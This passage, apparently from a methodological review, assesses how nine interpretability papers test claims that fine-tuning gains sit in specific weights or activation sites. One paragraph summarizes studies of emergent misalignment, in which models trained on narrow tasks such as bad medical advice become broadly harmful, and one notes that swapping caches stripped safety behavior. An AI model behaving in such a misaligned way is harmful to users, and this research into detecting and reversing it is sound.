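Nief and colleagues tested removal by leaving out the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the final token, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When they left them out at only the final token, most models also scored near zero, but GPT-2 XL did much better. So in GPT-2 XL the two places are necessary together, but the final token is not necessary by itself.

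Loos and Eberle meet the removal standard in their main experiments, where using the base model's cache removed most conventions and dispositions. Sun and colleagues removed groups of heads and neurons and saw performance drop, but it is unclear how much of the fine-tuning gain this removed. Chaudhury's result fails the standard because putting the base model's activations into the tuned model changed little. If the middle layers stored the tuned model's preferences, this patch should have weakened them.

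Panigrahi and colleagues did the most complete check of side effects in the sample, measuring each region's effect on eight tasks. Papers with narrower checks received partial verdicts. Sun and colleagues compared different instructions, He and colleagues tested general image classification on a merged model rather than separately for each region, and Loos and Eberle checked coherence and repetition. Checking fluency isn't enough, because a patched model can write fluent text and still have lost an unrelated skill.

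Comparison regions are the most common test, but some comparisons are much harder to pass than others. Nief and colleagues use the hardest one. They graft fine-tuned weights at all the other tokens, which tests every alternative set of positions at once, as long as adding fine-tuned weights never hurts. They also tested the film's title in prompts that mention it. The title alone was not enough, but grafting at both the title and the final token gave better recall than grafting at the final token alone.

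Todd and colleagues compared the top 16 directions of difference with the 14 dimensions of the circles, which is a harder test than a comparison with random directions. The top 16 directions did far better. Sun and colleagues compared components chosen by two different scores.

Prakash and colleagues made an easier comparison, testing their circuit against ten random ones with the same number of heads at each position. The random circuits averaged 0% to 1% accuracy, while guessing among the seven objects would give about 14%, so keeping random heads and replacing the rest with their means evidently broke the model. The comparison shows that the 72 heads were far from arbitrary, but not whether a search elsewhere could have found another set that worked. It also tests the whole skill instead of the improvement from fine-tuning.

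No paper clearly meets the standard for repeated runs. Balashov compared seeds, but the sets of changed weights overlapped only partly. Prakash and colleagues found similar circuits in their two arithmetic-trained models, but the models were trained with different methods. One would also expect some similarity if both models kept using inherited heads. Loos and Eberle varied the training settings, and the results for conventions changed with them. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, two kinds of training each produced a few directions that transferred most of the gain, but this doesn't show whether the directions were the same.

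Loos and Eberle are also the only ones to meet the mediation standard, because they patched in both directions and measured behavior. Prakash and colleagues and Todd and colleagues inserted fine-tuned activations into the base model, but neither paper appears to report the matching removal. Nief and colleagues' graft at the first actor's name works like an activation patch, because it affects the base model's later computations only through the keys and values it produces. On its own, the graft restored only some of the recall. Sun and colleagues scored similarity instead of answers, and Chaudhury replaced a layer's whole state, which is a weak test, as discussed earlier.

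### Three borderline cells

A reader could give Panigrahi and colleagues almost any verdict for repeated runs. A strict reader could say "none", because they compared the accuracy of regions from different data samples but not the regions themselves. Another could say "failed", because small grafts stopped working after ordinary single-task training with AdamW.

But small regions reappeared when Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on several tasks at once with AdamW, even without the penalty. Each region helped only with its own task and similar ones, and the regions overlapped little. The researchers speculate that having to do well on many tasks encourages a model to localize its skills. Whether a small region exists may therefore depend on both the optimizer and what else the model is learning. "Partly met" seems the fairest rating, since sufficient regions recurred across data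 samples but not across all training methods.

The removal cell for Prakash and colleagues is "none", although they did remove heads. They started with 90 heads and dropped those that contributed too little to the circuit. To judge a head $v$, they removed a set $K$ of other heads and measured how much further accuracy fell when they also removed $v$. If $F$ is the accuracy of what is left of the circuit $C$, the head's contribution is

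$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}$$

They kept a head if its contribution was at least 1%, which left 72 heads. For example, if accuracy is 50% without $K$ and 48% without $K$ and $v$, the contribution of $v$ is 2/48, or about 4%, and the head stays. This handles redundancy carefully, because it tests a head while possible substitutes are missing. But they used it to find the circuit in Llama-7B before fine-tuning, with all the heads outside the circuit already replaced by their means. The result helps show which heads the base model uses, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models would lose their 16-point gain without those heads. A more lenient rule would make this cell "partly met".

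Nief and colleagues have the strongest case for a "met" rating on repeated runs, because their results were similar across three datasets that could be regarded as new samples for the same skill. However, each dataset taught different facts, so these were not repeated attempts to learn the same thing. The researchers also chose which token positions to test instead of searching for them, and a short prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" offers few alternatives. Agreement on two positions is therefore much easier to achieve than agreement on 8,500 weights out of 85 million.

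Moving all three cells up one step would raise the total for "met" from 11 to 13 of 54. Both additions would be for repeated runs, where the count would rise from zero to two of nine.

### Differences by year and by type of claim

Removal tests are more common in the later papers. None was found in the three papers from 2023 and 2024, while four of the six from 2025 and 2026 include one, counting Chaudhury's failed test. This difference could easily be due to chance. If four of the nine papers were picked at random, there would be a 12% chance that none came from the earliest three.

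The type of claim explains the pattern at least as well. The table counts papers that ran each test at all, whatever the result.

| Type of named part | Grafting | Removal | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of individual weights (3 papers) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Activation sites (4 papers) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Weights of chosen components, or weights used at chosen tokens (2 papers) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

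Researchers mostly ran the tests that suited their existing tools, which meant copying weights if they had searched for weights and patching if they had studied activations. Only Nief et al. and Sun et al. set out to compare the two approaches, and their papers include both kinds of evidence.

The missing removal tests for sets of weights are the easiest to add. Anyone who has grafted a region can test its removal by inverting the mask, which takes one more evaluation per region and no training. Repeated runs take much more compute because each requires another fine-tuned model and usually another search. This may explain why researchers reported partial versions of that test, such as several scores from different data samples, instead of comparing locations across runs.

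Other studies that patch between models also tend to test only one direction. Loos and Eberle summarize several on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow task such as giving bad medical advice. In one of them, *The piggyback hypothesis of generalization*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced misaligned models' cache for everything before the user's message with the base model's, and the models became aligned again. The same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones. A related study, *The persona hierarchy model*, patched the base model's residual stream into fine-tuned models one layer at a time. Behaviors that appeared only in narrow settings depended on the opening instructions and the marker before the user's message, while those that spread widely depended on the marker before the answer.

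Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) also patched base activations into a fine-tuned model whose misalignment had returned despite a defense applied during training. Patching the prompt positions reduced the misalignment, most strongly at earlier layers. All three studies show that fine-tuned models rely on altered activations at certain places. According to Loos and Eberle, none of them inserts fine-tuned activations into the base model to test whether they are enough to produce the behavior.

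Prakash and colleagues have the opposite gap, because they tested insertion but not removal. Loos and Eberle also describe *How post-training reshapes LLMs* (2025), which transferred activations in both directions. Whether the transfer worked depended on its direction and on the property involved, such as knowledge, truthfulness or refusal. A result in one direction therefore doesn't reliably predict the result in the other.

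The nine-paper sample leaves out some well-known work. Wang and colleagues (2022) identified "skill neurons", but Panigrahi and colleagues point out that this was in prompt-tuned models. Prompt tuning learns input vectors without changing the model's weights, so there is no weight change to graft or revert. Jain and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on precisely defined tasks, and Loos and Eberle summarize their finding as a minimal "wrapper" around existing abilities. Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the activation directions that control emergent misalignment. Adding more studies of directions could change the proportion of papers that meet each standard, particularly for mediation and repeated runs.

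### When fewer tests are enough

Applying all six standards to every paper would be unfair, because some claims need much less evidence. Someone who wants to store many fine-tuned models in less space needs to know that a small region is enough, but not that it is the only one. Someone who wants to stop a harmful behavior needs an intervention that works without damaging anything else, even if the behavior could also be stopped elsewhere.

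| Claim | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| A small region can reproduce the gain | Grafting, scored from the base model's level |
| Changing this part can control the behavior | The intervention itself and side effects |
| The fine-tuned model depends on this part in particular | Removal, side effects and comparison regions |
| Training on this task usually puts the skill here | The tests in the row above, in repeated runs |
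| This region works through that activation site | Grafting with the site held at its base activations |

By this standard, Panigrahi et al. and He et al. both have adequate evidence that small regions can reproduce most of the gain in the models they studied most closely. He et al. mainly wanted to merge models and save storage. For those purposes, it doesn't matter whether another region would have worked as well, and the better test is whether the merged model performs well.

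Control still requires a thorough check of side effects. Loos and Eberle suggest that running a fine-tuned model with the base model's cache for the prompt might reduce unintended behavior such as harmful answers. But they cite a study that tried this with instruction-tuned models, and most became more harmful, presumably because the swap also removed safety behavior that developers had added. A removal test on one unwanted behavior would not have revealed this.

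The defense works only if the wording stays within the weaker claim. Panigrahi et al. make clear what they measured by explaining in their abstract that a region is "responsible" for performance in the sense that grafting it nearly recovers the fine-tuned model's results. Later they write that the mask "denotes the location of the skill", which a reader could easily take to mean that the fine-tuned model depends on those weights. The abstract of He et al. describes their regions as "containing essential skills" and as "responsible for finetuned performance". Grafting supports this wording if it means only that the regions are enough to perform the tasks, but if it means that the fine-tuned models need those regions, the claim requires a removal test.
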